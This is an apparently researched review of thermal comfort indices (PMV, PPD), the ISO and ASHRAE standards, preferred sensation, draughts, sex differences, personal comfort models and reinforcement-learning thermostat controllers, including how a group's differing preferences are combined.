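Tse, So and colleagues surveyed commercial offices and concluded in *The validity of predicted mean vote for air-conditioned offices* that PMV was an appropriate index for air-conditioned ones. There are also three reasonable objections to how researchers test PMV: it is meant for groups, field researchers measure its inputs badly, and bad inputs make the slope look too flat.

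The objection about groups is a good answer to the most quoted numbers. Even in the climate chambers, people in the same uniform at the same temperature voted differently, so no index that gives them all the same score could predict every vote. The 34% accuracy and the $R^2$ of 0.08 therefore largely reflect how much people differ. They matter to anyone who uses PMV for a private office, which the standards allow, but they are weak evidence against using it to predict for a group.

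Group averages are a better test, and PMV can do well on them. Rupp and colleagues sorted office records into approximate field studies, kept those with more than 30 votes, and added the insulation of a chair:

| Offices | Field studies | Average vote | PMV with chair | PMV without chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-conditioned | 175 | 0.04 | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Naturally ventilated | 86 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

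With the chair included, PMV is within 0.13 of the average vote in both kinds of office. This is the best field evidence for the index, but errors in different buildings can cancel, as they can in the overall result of Humphreys and Nicol's test. The air-conditioned offices also averaged 23.5 °C, close to neutral, where PMV does best. When Rupp and colleagues compared votes with PMV across a range of temperatures, PMV predicted that people in air-conditioned offices would feel colder than they reported, although adding the chair reduced the error.

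Failure to count the insulation of chairs probably doesn't explain PMV's poor performance in the larger test. Rupp and colleagues asked contributors to the second database how they had estimated clothing insulation, and found that most of the recorded values already included a chair. In offices, the average recorded value was 0.74 clo, the same as Rupp and colleagues' own average for clothes and chair together. The inputs are still uncertain, because the published papers didn't make clear whether the figure included a chair for 27,309 records, and 11 of the 24 research groups Rupp and colleagues wrote to never answered.

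Errors like these can flatten a slope even if the formula is perfect. Take a set of rooms whose true PMV is always between −1 and 1, and add random mistakes in clothing and activity. Some rooms will now have a calculated PMV of 2. The people in them vote according to the real conditions, so their votes look surprisingly mild. For random errors unrelated to the true value, the relationship is

$$\text{observed slope} = \text{true slope} \times \frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}} + V_{\text{error}}}$$

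where $V_{\text{true}}$ is the variance of the true index and $V_{\text{error}}$ is the variance of the mistakes. Averaging the votes doesn't help, because the mistakes are in PMV.

The effect can be large. In *Outdoor Temperature and Indoor Thermal Comfort* (2000), Humphreys and Nicol argue that sensation near neutral really changes by about 0.5 units per degree, whereas older surveys in buildings without active heating or cooling had found an average of 0.23.

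Input errors alone could reduce a true slope of 1 to 0.41 only if they made up 59% of the variance in recorded PMV. Cheung and colleagues' figures imply that recorded PMV had a standard deviation of about 0.9, so the errors would need a standard deviation of about 0.7. Errors of that size are possible, since recording a typist as someone sitting still can change PMV by that much, but they would have to be typical of data that trained researchers collected.

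The chamber experiments give a better idea of how much of the exaggeration comes from the formula. Rohles's students all wore the same clothes and sat still, so there was little room for input error. Their average vote rose by about 0.78 for each unit of PMV, so the formula exaggerates somewhat even with good inputs. The rest of the drop to 0.41 has to come from differences between chambers and ordinary buildings, such as bad inputs or people adapting to their surroundings, which Cheung and colleagues think is probably the largest cause. They could not separate input errors from model errors.

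So the low accuracy for individuals mostly doesn't matter, and the slope of 0.41 probably makes the formula look worse than it is. The errors in individual buildings are harder to dismiss, since averaging the votes removes most of the differences between people. Errors caused by bad inputs still matter for a controller that uses PMV, because its inputs are usually worse than those of a researcher with a cart. If the controller assumes the same clothing and activity every day, its error in a given room will be roughly constant. It could hold an office 2.4 °C too warm all year while reporting a PMV of zero.

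### Categories narrower than the measurement error

Category A, the narrowest of ISO's three, limits PMV to within 0.2 of neutral, which is a band about 1.3 °C wide for a typist in summer clothes. The three categories are I, II and III in European standards.

Some designers and building managers aim for category I, the top category, because they expect it to be the most comfortable. Carlucci, Erba and colleagues write in *ASHRAE Likelihood of Dissatisfaction* that the European standards originally reserved category I for fragile people in hospitals and care centres, and that category II was the appropriate choice for new buildings. They cite an estimate that moving from category I to II would theoretically save 10 to 40% of the energy.

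Besides rough estimates of metabolic rate, measurement errors and the choice of chair can make it hard to tell whether a room meets category A. Carlucci and colleagues describe an analysis that traced errors in the six inputs through to PMV and found that the resulting error could be practically as large as the category A range, even with instruments that met the international standard. In Rupp and colleagues' calculations, people wearing 1 clo at 20 °C have a PMV of −0.36, which is category B, but sitting in executive chairs raises it to −0.14, which is category A.

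ISO acknowledged in the standard that category A can be difficult to verify, and suggested checking the temperature range instead. That is easier, but Carlucci and colleagues point out that it probably amounts to assuming the other inputs contain no error. They also cite an analysis of large American and European field databases, which concluded that category A was too narrow for people to distinguish. A controller targeting this band would use energy to correct errors in its own measurements, with no benefit that occupants could feel.

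### How the standards responded

ASHRAE dropped PPD from the 2017 edition of Standard 55. Cheung and colleagues attribute this to field studies in which PPD was only weakly related to the dissatisfaction people reported. The change was not very visible. ASHRAE's announcement (2017) highlighted simpler language and a new requirement to account for direct sunlight on occupants. The new edition, *Thermal Environmental Conditions for Human Occupancy* (2017), still listed a binding appendix titled "Computer Program for Calculation of PMV-PPD" in its contents.

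ASHRAE kept PMV and removed PPD, which may have been the better part of the model. Near neutral, PPD, Fanger's curve from votes to dissatisfaction, held up fairly well when Cheung and colleagues applied it to real votes. Most of the trouble came from PMV. ISO kept both in its 2025 edition, along with the categories, which are in a non-binding annex of examples.

The two organisations also use different versions of PMV. ASHRAE modified the formula for moving air, so the same room can get different scores under the two standards. The WELL building certificate accepts either. Tartarini and Schiavon (2025), in *On the accuracy of ASHRAE and ISO PMV models*, tested both on the second ASHRAE database. Each was right about a third of the time, and ASHRAE's more complicated version was somewhat more biased, especially at air speeds of 0.2 metres per second or more. Because they used the same database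 as Cheung and colleagues, the similar accuracy is a check on the earlier analysis but doesn't independently confirm it in new buildings.

They advise using PMV only between −0.5 and 0.5, to judge whether a large group is likely to feel neutral. Outside that range, they argue, it shows which side of neutral people are on but can't distinguish slightly warm from warm or hot. They also want the standards to say how many people make a large enough group, and whether one person counts. This recommended use is much narrower than the use of PPD in a reward function. PPD rises steeply between a PMV of 1 and a PMV of 2, and a controller will use energy to avoid that increase even though the field data give little evidence that it is real.

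## Is a neutral sensation what people want?

Fanger assumed, without testing it, that people want to feel neither warm nor cool. If PMV predicted the average vote perfectly, a controller that held it at zero would give the average occupant that sensation. But if people prefer a different sensation, a more accurate formula will only bring the room more reliably to the wrong temperature.

### Four questions about one room

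On a July afternoon an office is at 25 °C, and a researcher asks an accountant who works there four questions:

| Judgement | Question | Her answer | What a controller would do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensation | How warm or cold do you feel? | Neutral | Leave the room alone |
| Preference | Would you like to be warmer, cooler or unchanged? | Cooler | Cool the room |
| Acceptability | Are these conditions acceptable? | Yes | Leave it alone, or let it warm up a little to save energy |
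| Satisfaction | Are you satisfied with the temperature at work? | No | Nothing obvious |

Her answers are consistent. She concentrates better in cooler air, she puts up with 25 °C because it is July, and she is dissatisfied mostly because a window doesn't open. PPD predicts dissatisfaction from sensation alone, so it would count her as satisfied.

ISO's separate standard for comfort questionnaires, ISO 10551, distinguishes sensation, comfort, preference, acceptance and tolerance. Schweiker, André and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating assumptions of scales for subjective assessment of thermal environments* that someone has to decide which of these judgements should determine a building's setpoints, because the best temperature may depend on the choice.

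### Asking people what they would like to feel

The direct way to test whether people want to feel neutral is to ask them how they feel and how they would like to feel. Humphreys and Hancock (2007), in *Do people like to feel 'neutral'?*, did this at university lectures and in homes, and collected 868 pairs of answers. On 57% of occasions, people wanted to feel something other than neutral. A 2006 conference paper with the same main title reported 48% for the same number of comparisons, so "about half" is a safer summary than either figure.

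The desired sensation varied between people, and for the same person at different times. It also depended to some extent on how people already felt. Between neutral and warm, those who felt warmer tended to want a warmer sensation. Perhaps people who liked warmth had arranged to be warm, or perhaps people had come to like the sensation they already had. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

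Humphreys and Hancock recommend adjusting every vote for the desired sensation. The simplest adjustment is a subtraction:

$$\text{distance from what the person wants} = \text{actual sensation} - \text{desired sensation}$$

Fanger's rule counts someone who feels slightly cool (−1) as satisfied, even if they want to feel slightly warm (+1), which is two units away. It also counts someone who feels warm (+2) as dissatisfied, even if they want to feel warm. Humphreys and Hancock found that adjusting for the sensation people wanted changed both the distribution of comfort and the best temperature for the group.

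For a whole group, the error from aiming at neutral may be small. *Do people like to feel "neutral"?* analysed two large field databases and found that many people who wanted no change in their thermal state did not feel neutral. They tended to prefer feeling slightly warmer than neutral when it was warm indoors and slightly cooler than neutral when it was hot outdoors, by about a third of a scale unit in each case. PMV rises by about 0.3 per °C for a lightly dressed office worker, while Humphreys and Nicol put the real change in sensation at about 0.5, so a third of a unit corresponds to roughly 0.7 to 1.1 °C. That is a small difference for a building, although a third of a unit is most of the width of ISO's category A.

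In a study of four office buildings that Schweiker and colleagues cite, people wanted a sensation other than neutral in 36% of 313 responses.

### What the words mean to the people who read them

All of these results depend on words such as "slightly warm" and "neutral". Researchers usually assume that the seven points on the sensation scale are equally far apart, that the middle three are comfortable, and that the words mean the same thing everywhere.

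To test these assumptions, Schweiker and colleagues analysed 8,225 paper questionnaires completed by university students in 26 countries, in 21 languages. Each student was given a 100-millimetre line with a word fixed at each end, and marked where the words in between belonged. In later tasks, the students placed the sensation words, from "cold" to "hot", on one line for comfort and another for acceptability. This showed how they understood the whole scale without exposing them to heat or cold.

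The usual assumptions seem to hold fairly well on average. The sensation words were nearly equally spaced, though a statistical test rejected exact equality. When students circled the part of the scale they considered comfortable, they most often included "slightly cool", "neutral" and "slightly warm".

But a statistical method that groups similar answers found six patterns in how students related sensation to comfort. The largest group associated comfort with the warm words. Another group matched the textbook view, with comfort in the middle three words. A third extended comfort as far as "cool", and two more put it firmly on the cool side. The last group, of about 500 students, spaced the words evenly from comfortable at the cold end to extremely uncomfortable at the hot end, which made "neutral" uncomfortable. Some of these students may have misunderstood the task, but the pattern was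 most common in Nigeria and Malaysia, where it is hot all year. Schweiker and colleagues think the answers should count as valid unless further analysis shows otherwise.

The "warm comfort" pattern was most common in autumn and winter, and the "cool comfort" pattern in summer and wet seasons. Language mattered too: the German questionnaire produced an unusually large number of "warm comfort" answers, and the Farsi one an unusually large number of "cool comfort" answers. Translation could explain part of this. In an earlier study, Arabic-speaking students translated "cool" with a word that means moderate or mild. Languages also go with climates, and the analysis did not separate the two. (Cheung and colleagues found that in some climates people objected least when they felt somewhat cool.)

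These groups may be unreliable, because some students found the questionnaire difficult and only a third of all the questionnaires were fully completed. Of the 1,703 students who said they had meant to space the sensation words equally, 39% drew clearly unequal spaces, even with a tolerance of nearly 7 millimetres. The best evidence that the groups are real comes from a separate part of the questionnaire, where students reported how warm and how comfortable they felt at that moment. Within each group, those two votes were related in much the same way as in the drawings.

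If a German student in January uses "slightly warm" to mean pleasantly warm, they may want the same temperature that someone else calls neutral. Some of Humphreys and Hancock's 57% could therefore reflect differences in how people use the words. This makes little difference for a controller, because a room held at the temperature such people call "neutral" would still be cooler than they want.

Asking people about preference instead of sensation would still leave the problem of wording. Schweiker and colleagues left the preference scale out of their study because earlier trials suggested that people often misread it. They also found that many students considered slightly uncomfortable conditions acceptable, so a survey about acceptability sets a lower standard than one about comfort.

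### Why a steady room gives no pleasure

In interviews that Schweiker and colleagues describe, only four of 61 people associated anything positive with "neither cold nor warm". One physiological reason to expect this is that the pleasantness of heat or cold depends on the state of the body, an effect known as *alliesthesia*. A breeze is pleasant to someone who is too hot but unpleasant to someone who is chilled. In *Sensory pleasure*, Cabanac (1979) argued that pleasure is a sign that a stimulus is useful to the body. Heat or cold is useful when it moves the body back towards balance.

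In Fanger's terms, the person in the breeze has a thermal load, and the moving air reduces it. In a steady room with a PMV of zero there is no load, so extra warmth or coolness can only push the body away from balance. PMV could not register the pleasure anyway, because its inputs describe only the present. It gives the same score to someone who has been sitting at a desk for three hours and someone who has just come in from the heat, if their clothing and activity are the same. *Thermal pleasure in built environments* (Parkinson and de Dear, 2015) makes a similar criticism of standards that treat neutrality as the best state for occupants.

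Most of the early evidence for alliesthesia came from people whose core temperature had changed, which rarely happens in an office. In the next paper of the series, Parkinson, de Dear and Candido (2016) tested milder conditions. Thirteen people went through a sequence of sudden and gradual temperature changes in climate chambers. Every minute they rated how pleasant it felt, from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant). Some conditions made them sweat or shiver slightly, but they also reported pleasure in conditions where the body can hold its temperature without doing either.

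In *Predicting thermal pleasure experienced in dynamic environments from simulated cutaneous thermoreceptor activity*, Parkinson, Zhang and colleagues (2021) returned to the warm part of this experiment. The average rating fell as people warmed up and rose both times they moved to a cooler room, after a mild exposure and after exercise in a warm room. The four people who generally preferred cool conditions kept enjoying the cool room for the remaining 35 minutes, while the others responded less strongly.

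Nerve endings in the skin probably explain the speed of the response. Cold receptors lie only 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres below the surface. When the skin cools, their firing rate rises to as much as 30 times its previous level, then settles once the temperature is steady. Parkinson and colleagues simulated this activity from measured skin temperatures and used it to predict the ratings. In an experiment with 22 other people, the average error was about half a unit or less when a fan blew on the face. When the fan was behind them, the error for people who preferred cool conditions rose to about 1.5 units, because the model was using forehead temperatures. Pleasure is predictable to some extent, but only with skin temperature measurements that ordinary offices don't have.

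The last two papers in the series tested heating or cooling part of the body, using contact heating (Parkinson and de Dear, 2016) and moving air (Parkinson and de Dear, 2017). In *Thermal Pleasure and Alliesthesia in the Built Environment*, a thesis based on the series, Parkinson (2016) concludes that moderate local changes can be pleasant at the edges of the comfort zone if they counter the overall skin temperature. For example, a warm seat can please someone who is slightly cool. But the effect was weaker and more ambiguous in mild conditions, and it varied a lot between people.

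The best predictor of pleasure was how unpleasant people had found the conditions beforehand. This makes pleasure risky to maximise, because a controller rewarded for high pleasure ratings could learn to let a room become stuffy and then cool it. A reward that also penalised unpleasant minutes would discourage this, but someone would have to decide how many minutes of mild discomfort a few minutes of pleasure are worth.

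Uneven conditions do not always require that trade-off. *Progress in thermal comfort research over the last twenty years* (de Dear, Akimoto and colleagues, 2013) describes a chamber experiment in which participants had cool air at the face and chest, a heated chair back, and heating for the legs and feet. At room temperatures of 20, 22 and 26 °C, participants rated this mixture as more acceptable than a uniform room. They controlled the equipment themselves, which may explain some of the benefit.

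### From draughts to breezes

Standards treated moving air mainly as a nuisance for years. In the late 1980s Fanger and colleagues exposed people in a laboratory to air at different speeds and recorded how many complained of a draught. The result was a formula for the percentage of people dissatisfied, which ASHRAE (2009) reproduces:

$$DR = (34 - t_a)\,(v - 0.05)^{0.62}\,(0.37\,v\,Tu + 3.14)$$

Here $t_a$ is the air temperature in °C, $v$ is the air speed in metres per second, and $Tu$ is the turbulence as a percentage. ASHRAE set the limit at 20%. With the 35% turbulence typical of mixed ventilation, air at 26 °C moving at 0.3 metres per second gives 24%, which is over the limit.

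In this formula, more air movement always increases the number of dissatisfied people at any temperature below 34 °C. The formula has no term for how warm people feel, so it cannot represent someone who is hot and would like a breeze. The 80% target in ASHRAE's standard was one-sided in the same way. It allowed for 10% of people to be dissatisfied with their overall warmth and another 10% because of local discomfort such as draughts, but added nothing for air movement that people enjoyed.

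The experiments also had a flaw. Fanger and colleagues intended the formula for people who felt neutral, but as they raised the air speed in steps, their subjects felt steadily cooler. A later study found that when people felt one scale unit cooler than neutral, two to three times as many were dissatisfied with draughts as when they felt neutral. The formula therefore overstated how much draughts would bother neutral people, and overstated it even more for warm people.

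In a detailed survey of office workers in one naturally ventilated building, *Air movement preferences observed in office buildings* found that about half wanted more air movement and only 4% wanted less. The proportions were the same where the air was already moving faster than 0.2 metres per second, which was in effect the limit in the standards. One such building is a narrow basis for a rule, but *Draft or breeze?* examined 6,148 surveys from 48 buildings and also found that complaints of too little air movement far outnumbered complaints of too much. People welcomed moving air when they were warm and felt it as a draught when they were cool.

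Answers like these might have been about stale air, or people might have changed their minds once they felt the breeze. Research that ASHRAE began in 1998 tested the second possibility by giving people in a laboratory the extra air movement they had asked for. De Dear and colleagues report that the preference for more air movement generally held up, although individuals differed widely.

Until January 2009, ASHRAE let designers use faster air to offset a higher temperature only if the occupants controlled the air speed directly. It then deleted the draught formula and set limits for people without control that depend on temperature: 0.15 metres per second below 22.5 °C, about 0.3 at 24 °C, and 0.8 above 25.5 °C. At 26 °C and 0.8 metres per second, the deleted formula would have predicted about 90% dissatisfied, though it may not have been meant for air that fast. FMLink's *ASHRAE sets new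 thermal comfort standard* reported that the change became part of the 2010 edition, which replaced requirements mainly from climate chambers with provisions based on field studies.

This was mostly an out-of-range failure, which can be repaired with votes from people in the missing conditions, and ASHRAE repaired it that way. The revised standard still aims for neutrality. ASHRAE calculated the new limits from standard effective temperature, so that faster air at a higher temperature removes as much heat from the skin as slower air at a lower temperature. The standard now permits using fans to reach a neutral sensation, but it still does not count enjoyment of the breeze as a benefit.

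There was also a good reason for the old limits. De Dear and colleagues note that, for many years, discomfort from moving air was among the most common complaints about buildings in cold and temperate regions.

### Neutrality as a safe default

A manager who heats one room for 30 people usually doesn't know which sensation each of them wants, and cannot give it to all of them. If their preferences range from slightly cool to slightly warm, a room where they all feel neutral leaves nobody more than one point on the sensation scale from their preference. A room where they all feel slightly warm suits some of them but leaves others two points away.

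The field data support this argument. In Cheung and colleagues' analysis, people who felt neutral objected to their conditions far less often than people who felt cool or warm. PMV's zero is also closer to comfort than the label "neutral" suggests, since Fanger based it on measurements of comfortable people. And people in a steady room avoid the discomfort that tends to come before thermal pleasure.

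This is a good reason to penalise strong discomfort, as PPD does, but a much weaker reason to spend energy moving a room from 0.3 to 0, since the preferred sensation can shift by a third of a unit with the weather. The protection also depends on people feeling neutral, which a PMV of zero does not guarantee.

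## What is lost when people who differ are averaged?

How much comfort people lose at a compromise temperature depends on how much their preferences differ. *Drivers of diversity in human thermal perception* (Schweiker, Huebner and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a plot of field votes against indoor temperature, in which some people voted "much too cool" and others "much too warm" at every temperature between 22 and 28 °C. Temperature explained only 16% of the variation in votes.

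*Revisiting individual and group differences in thermal comfort based on ASHRAE database* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared occupants' thermal sensation votes at the same indoor temperature, to the nearest degree, in 25 field studies. In most of the studies, the votes were spread over 0.5 to 2 points of the seven-point scale. If sensation changes by half a point per degree, as Humphreys and Nicol estimate, this spread is equivalent to a difference of 1 to 4 °C in room temperature.

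Some of the spread in thermal comfort comes from clothing, activity and air movement, and some from the same person feeling different from one day to the next. The rest comes from lasting differences between people, and when those differences are large, no single temperature can satisfy everyone.

### Do women need warmer rooms?

In August 2015, Boris Kingma and Wouter van Marken Lichtenbelt of Maastricht University published a letter in *Nature Climate Change* arguing that comfort standards are inaccurate for women. Metabolic rate is an input to PMV, and the standard value for a person at rest, 58 W/m², is the rate of a 40-year-old man weighing 70 kg. They wrote that standard values may overestimate women's metabolic rate by up to 35%.

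Science News' *Building standards aren't to blame for chilly offices* describes their experiment. Sixteen young women in T-shirts and sweatpants did light office work while the room temperature went up and down and sensors recorded their skin temperature and heat production. They produced 48 W/m² on average, so the standard value is 21% too high for them. (The 35% comes from earlier research. Maastricht University's *Energy-efficient buildings by taking into account female metabolism* puts women's rate 20 to 35% below men's, which is a stronger claim than the one in the letter, because a rate 35% lower would make the standard value 54% too high.)

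The two researchers also used a model that calculates heat flow from inside the body to the skin and from the skin to the room, so its results can differ between slim and heavy people. The women were comfortable at 23 to 26 °C, which is warmer than earlier calculations suggested.

Defenders of the standards replied that Fanger's model was never based on men alone. REHVA, the federation of European heating and ventilation associations, published the temperatures that men and women preferred when they sat still in the same clothes:

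| Experiments | Men | Women | People of each sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevins and Fanger, combined | 25.4 °C | 25.8 °C | 488 |
| Fanger and Langkilde, 1975 | 25.0 °C | 25.1 °C | 32 |

The first row covers all 976 people who sat still in the experiments behind PMV. In REMI Network's *ASHRAE rebuts new thermal comfort research*, Bjarne Olesen, a former chair of the Standard 55 committee, makes the same point with a round figure of 1,000 subjects. The two groups also preferred nearly the same temperature, which matters because an average of two very different groups can suit neither, even when the groups are equal in size.

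This can be true even if women produce less heat. In the chambers, 58 W/m² served as a label for sitting still, and Fanger fitted the formula to the votes of men and women who had that label. Correcting the label without refitting the formula would make the predictions for women worse. At 25.6 °C and 0.6 clo, PMV for a seated person is about 0. With 48 W/m² instead of 58, it falls to about −0.9 and doesn't reach zero until the room is at about 27.5 °C. The women in the chambers preferred 25.8 °C. (REHVA goes too far when it adds that metabolic rate is not an input to a heat balance. PMV's thermal load starts with it.)

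REHVA also objects that Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt tested no men. The 1975 experiment suggests that this matters. At their preferred temperatures, the women had skin 0.2 °C cooler than the men's and lost 2.9 grams less water per square metre per hour. Together these differences reduce heat loss by roughly 3 W/m², so if both groups were in heat balance, the women were producing that much less heat than the men. But the women in Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt's study produced 10 W/m² less than the standard value of 58 W/m², so perhaps men sitting still also produce less than the standard value.

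One of Kingma's arguments still holds. Engineers also use the metabolic rate to estimate how much heat occupants add to a building. If that figure is too high, they will overestimate the cooling the building needs, whatever temperature people prefer.

### Does clothing explain the gap?

If men and women in the same clothes want nearly the same temperature, why do women in offices so often report being cold? REHVA's main answer is clothing: women dress for summer while men keep their suits on. (Olesen also blames managers who cool offices below the recommended range.)

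The size of the effect is plausible. According to Itard and Bluyssen's figures, taking off 0.5 clo raises a seated worker's ideal temperature by 3 °C, or 0.6 °C per 0.1 clo. *Association of thermal perceptions, metabolic rate, clothing, and local skin temperature*, a study of people in air-conditioned offices, cites earlier work in which women preferred temperatures 1.0 to 2.5 °C higher than men did. Clothing alone would explain this if the women wore about 0.2 to 0.4 clo less. A gap of 0.2 clo is easy to believe, but 0.4 clo is most of the difference between winter and summer office clothes.

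Clothing is a weaker explanation for results from laboratories, where experimenters can give everyone the same outfit. The 2018 review by Schweiker and colleagues summarises an earlier one by Sami Karjalainen, in which 11 of 20 laboratory studies found that women preferred higher temperatures. It also covers a review in which 27 of 36 studies found no significant difference in neutral temperature between women and men. These counts are compatible, because a small study can easily miss a difference of half a degree.

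Kingma's later view is closer to the critics'. In an interview with National Geographic, he said that there is a huge overlap between the temperatures that suit men and women, and that differences in activity and clothing matter more than metabolism.

The sexes differ more clearly in how often they are dissatisfied. REHVA cites a meta-analysis in which women were more likely than men to express dissatisfaction, by a ratio of 1.74, and were more sensitive to departures from the best temperature, especially towards cold. So two groups can share an ideal temperature while one suffers more when the room is not at that temperature. PMV has no input for this difference in sensitivity, so a reward based on it gives the same penalty for a room that is 2 °C too cold whether the people in it barely notice or are miserable.

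### What age and body build add

Wang and colleagues compared groups across ASHRAE's database and found that, in 34,598 records, women felt neutral at 24.65 °C and men at 24.92 °C. They concluded that the difference was too small to matter in running a building and that researchers should pay more attention to other factors.

Their method makes this conclusion less secure than the sample size suggests. They predicted temperature from votes instead of votes from temperature. When votes are scattered, this pulls each group's neutral temperature towards the average temperature of the rooms it was in. For two groups that share the same rooms and have equally scattered votes,

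$$\text{difference found} = R^2 \times \text{real difference}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in votes that temperature explains. If that share is 16%, as in the plot in the 2018 review, a real difference of 1 °C shows up as 0.16 °C. The database therefore can't show that men and women need the same temperature, although it gives no support to the idea that women need a warmer one.

Body build made a bigger difference, with overweight people feeling neutral at a temperature 1.4 °C lower than people of normal weight. This makes physical sense because fat insulates the body and more muscle produces more heat, even at rest. Office studies in the 2018 review also found that comfort temperature fell as body mass index rose. But only 2,326 records in the database included height, weight and the other data needed, and Wang and colleagues tested one factor at a time. If the overweight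 people worked in cooler buildings, part of the 1.4 °C difference is due to the buildings.

Age shows how serious that problem can be. Teenagers in the database felt neutral at a temperature about 1 °C higher than adults did, but more than 60% of the teenage records came from a study of tropical classrooms. Fewer than 5% of the people whose age was recorded were over 60. The 2018 review found the wider evidence on age unclear. Studies that found a difference mostly reported that older people preferred warmer rooms, possibly because they are less active and have a slower metabolism, and that young children preferred cooler rooms than PMV predicts.

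None of these studies shows how much of the total spread is explained by sex, age, build and clothing together. Gail Brager, who ran the San Francisco office study, told Science News that preferred temperatures vary far more between any two people than between the sexes. A controller that used only each occupant's sex and age would probably still predict many occupants' preferences incorrectly.

### A model for each person

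A *personal comfort model* avoids group labels by learning from one person's answers or behaviour. Kim, Schiavon and Brager (2018), in *Personal comfort models*, presented this as a new paradigm for controlling buildings around their occupants. The model might use room temperature, the weather, and heart rate and skin temperature from a wearable sensor to predict whether the person wants to feel warmer, cooler or the same.

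Personal comfort models need more data than most office workers would agree to provide. *Personal thermal comfort models with wearable sensors* used data from 14 people who wore laboratory-grade sensors for at least 20 hours a day over two to four weeks. In *Personal comfort models based on a 6‐month experiment using environmental parameters*, 20 participants each answered more than 1,080 surveys, about six a day for 180 days.

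People also reveal what they want when they turn on a heater or a fan. Kim, Zhou, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in another paper titled *Personal comfort models*, used this behaviour to predict the thermal preferences of office workers. Their personal models had a median accuracy of 0.73, compared with 0.51 for PMV and the adaptive comfort model. In the mild conditions of that office, the conventional models predicted individuals' preferences only slightly better than random guessing. Data on how people used their own heating and cooling devices gave the best predictions.

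Later work reports similar accuracy. *Data-driven personal thermal comfort prediction* reviewed 25 studies from a ten-year period, and *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) gives a range of 0.65 to 0.85 for models that use wearable sensors. These figures can't be compared directly with PMV's 34% accuracy in ASHRAE's database, because most personal models predict one of three answers and PMV was predicting one of seven. In *Personal comfort model for automatic control of personal comfort systems*, Bogatu, Kazanci and colleagues (2022) reached up to 72% accuracy in predicting the sensations of people using personal heating and cooling, but moving from three answers to seven reduced accuracy by as much as 21 percentage points.

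Personal models also need to beat a constant guess, which cohort models failed to do. The 2026 paper reports results for 14 people, each with their own model. With eight hours of weather data included, the models' average accuracy was 0.715. But *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), averaged only 0.12. One participant's model had an accuracy of 0.89 and a kappa of exactly 0, and another's had an accuracy of 0.84 and a kappa of −0.09. For several participants, the model had learned little more than that the person usually wanted no change.

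### Using a personal model as a reward

The same paper then used these models to train RL controllers. At each step the controller chose one of 11 actions, from a large decrease in temperature to a large increase. Its reward was

$$R = w_c\,p_{\text{no change}} - w_a\,|a| - w_s\,s - w_e\,E$$

where $p_{\text{no change}}$ is the personal model's estimate, after the action, of the probability that the occupant wants no change. The other terms penalise the size of the action $a$, switching from one action to another ($s$ is 1 if the action changed and 0 otherwise), and a rough measure of energy use ($E$). The $w$ terms are weights.

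A personal comfort model replaces the average person in the reward with a particular person. But the tests involved no real room and no occupant who could report discomfort. The same model supplied the reward and scored the result, so a controller that exploited an error in the model would have scored well for doing so.

Comparing the controllers' actions with the participants' recorded preferences gives a partial check. Q-learning, a standard RL method, chose "no change" about 98% of the time. Its actions matched the recorded preferences 69% of the time, the best of the three methods, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was slightly below 0. It was also the most efficient, measured as predicted comfort per unit of intervention. A deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, was better at recognising when people wanted a change, but its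 accuracy was only 38 to 44% and it was always less efficient than Q-learning. Accuracy and efficiency therefore favoured a controller that rarely acted over one that was more responsive to people who were too hot or too cold.

All of these tests dealt with one person at a time. Even a perfect model of every occupant wouldn't determine what a controller should do when the occupants disagree.

### Three people and one thermostat

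Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share an office. Ana is most comfortable at 21 °C, Ben at 22 °C and Carla at 26 °C. The controller has these three preferences as inputs and must set one temperature.

| Rule | Temperature | Distance from ideal (Ana, Ben, Carla) | Temperature if Carla reports 30 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23 °C | 2, 1, 3 °C | 24.3 °C |
| Median | 22 °C | 1, 0, 4 °C | 22 °C |
| Protect the worst-off | 23.5 °C | 2.5, 1.5, 2.5 °C | 25.5 °C |

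Each rule minimises a different measure of the group's discomfort. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, the median minimises the sum of distances, and the midpoint between Ana and Carla minimises the largest distance. A programmer who squares the comfort penalty because squares are easy to optimise has therefore chosen the mean, perhaps without noticing that this is a choice about fairness.

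Fanger instead wanted to satisfy as many people as possible. Suppose each person tolerates a temperature within 1.5 °C of their ideal. Then 22 °C satisfies Ana and Ben, but the mean of 23 °C satisfies only Ben, so averaging people's ideals can leave most of them dissatisfied. Protecting the worst-off also satisfies only Ben, although it avoids the 4 °C gap that the median leaves for Carla.

The rules also differ in whether people can gain by misreporting their preferences. If Carla reports 30 °C instead of 26 °C, the mean rises to 24.3 °C, which is closer to what she wants. The rule that protects the worst-off is even easier to exploit, because the temperature rises half a degree for every degree she adds. The median stays at 22 °C however high a temperature she reports. She could change it only by reporting less than 22 °C, which would make her colder.

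Ana and Ben can exaggerate too. Suppose the system sets the temperature to the mean of the reports and accepts any report from 15 to 30 °C. Carla reports 30, Ana reports 15, and Ben, who wants exactly 22 °C, reports 21. The mean is 22 °C, and none of them can get closer to their ideal by changing their report. The temperature is reasonable, but all three reports are false, and a system that learned from them would record that Ana prefers 15 °C.

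The median avoids this as long as each person gets less comfortable the further the room is from their ideal. But it ignores sincere extremes as well as exaggerated ones. If Carla fell ill and really needed 30 °C, the median would still be 22 °C. The controller can't determine from the number she reports whether she is exaggerating, so protecting her requires other information.

### Systems that have tried to combine preferences

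Williams, Shafipour and colleagues, in *Rethinking Comfort Profiles in Adaptive Building Energy Management Systems*, propose giving extra weight to people with particular needs, such as children, elderly people and people with disabilities or health conditions. They reject weights based on authority or financial status. If Carla counted twice, the mean would rise from 23 to 23.75 °C. They have not tested the proposal. If people can gain by claiming priority, they may exaggerate their needs instead of their preferred temperatures. The researchers plan to develop an objective measure of who should have priority, and to survey people on whether the decisions seem fair.

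Laftchiev, Romeres and Nikovski (2021), in *Personalizing Individual Comfort in the Group Setting*, handled unreliable reports differently. They collected data from an open office in Japan where workers could change the air-conditioning setpoints. They note that people in shared rooms may ask for more heat or cooling than they need in order to get relief quickly, which wastes energy and makes others uncomfortable. They therefore treated a setpoint change only as evidence that the person had been uncomfortable at the temperature and humidity measured near their desk, and did not use the number the person chose.

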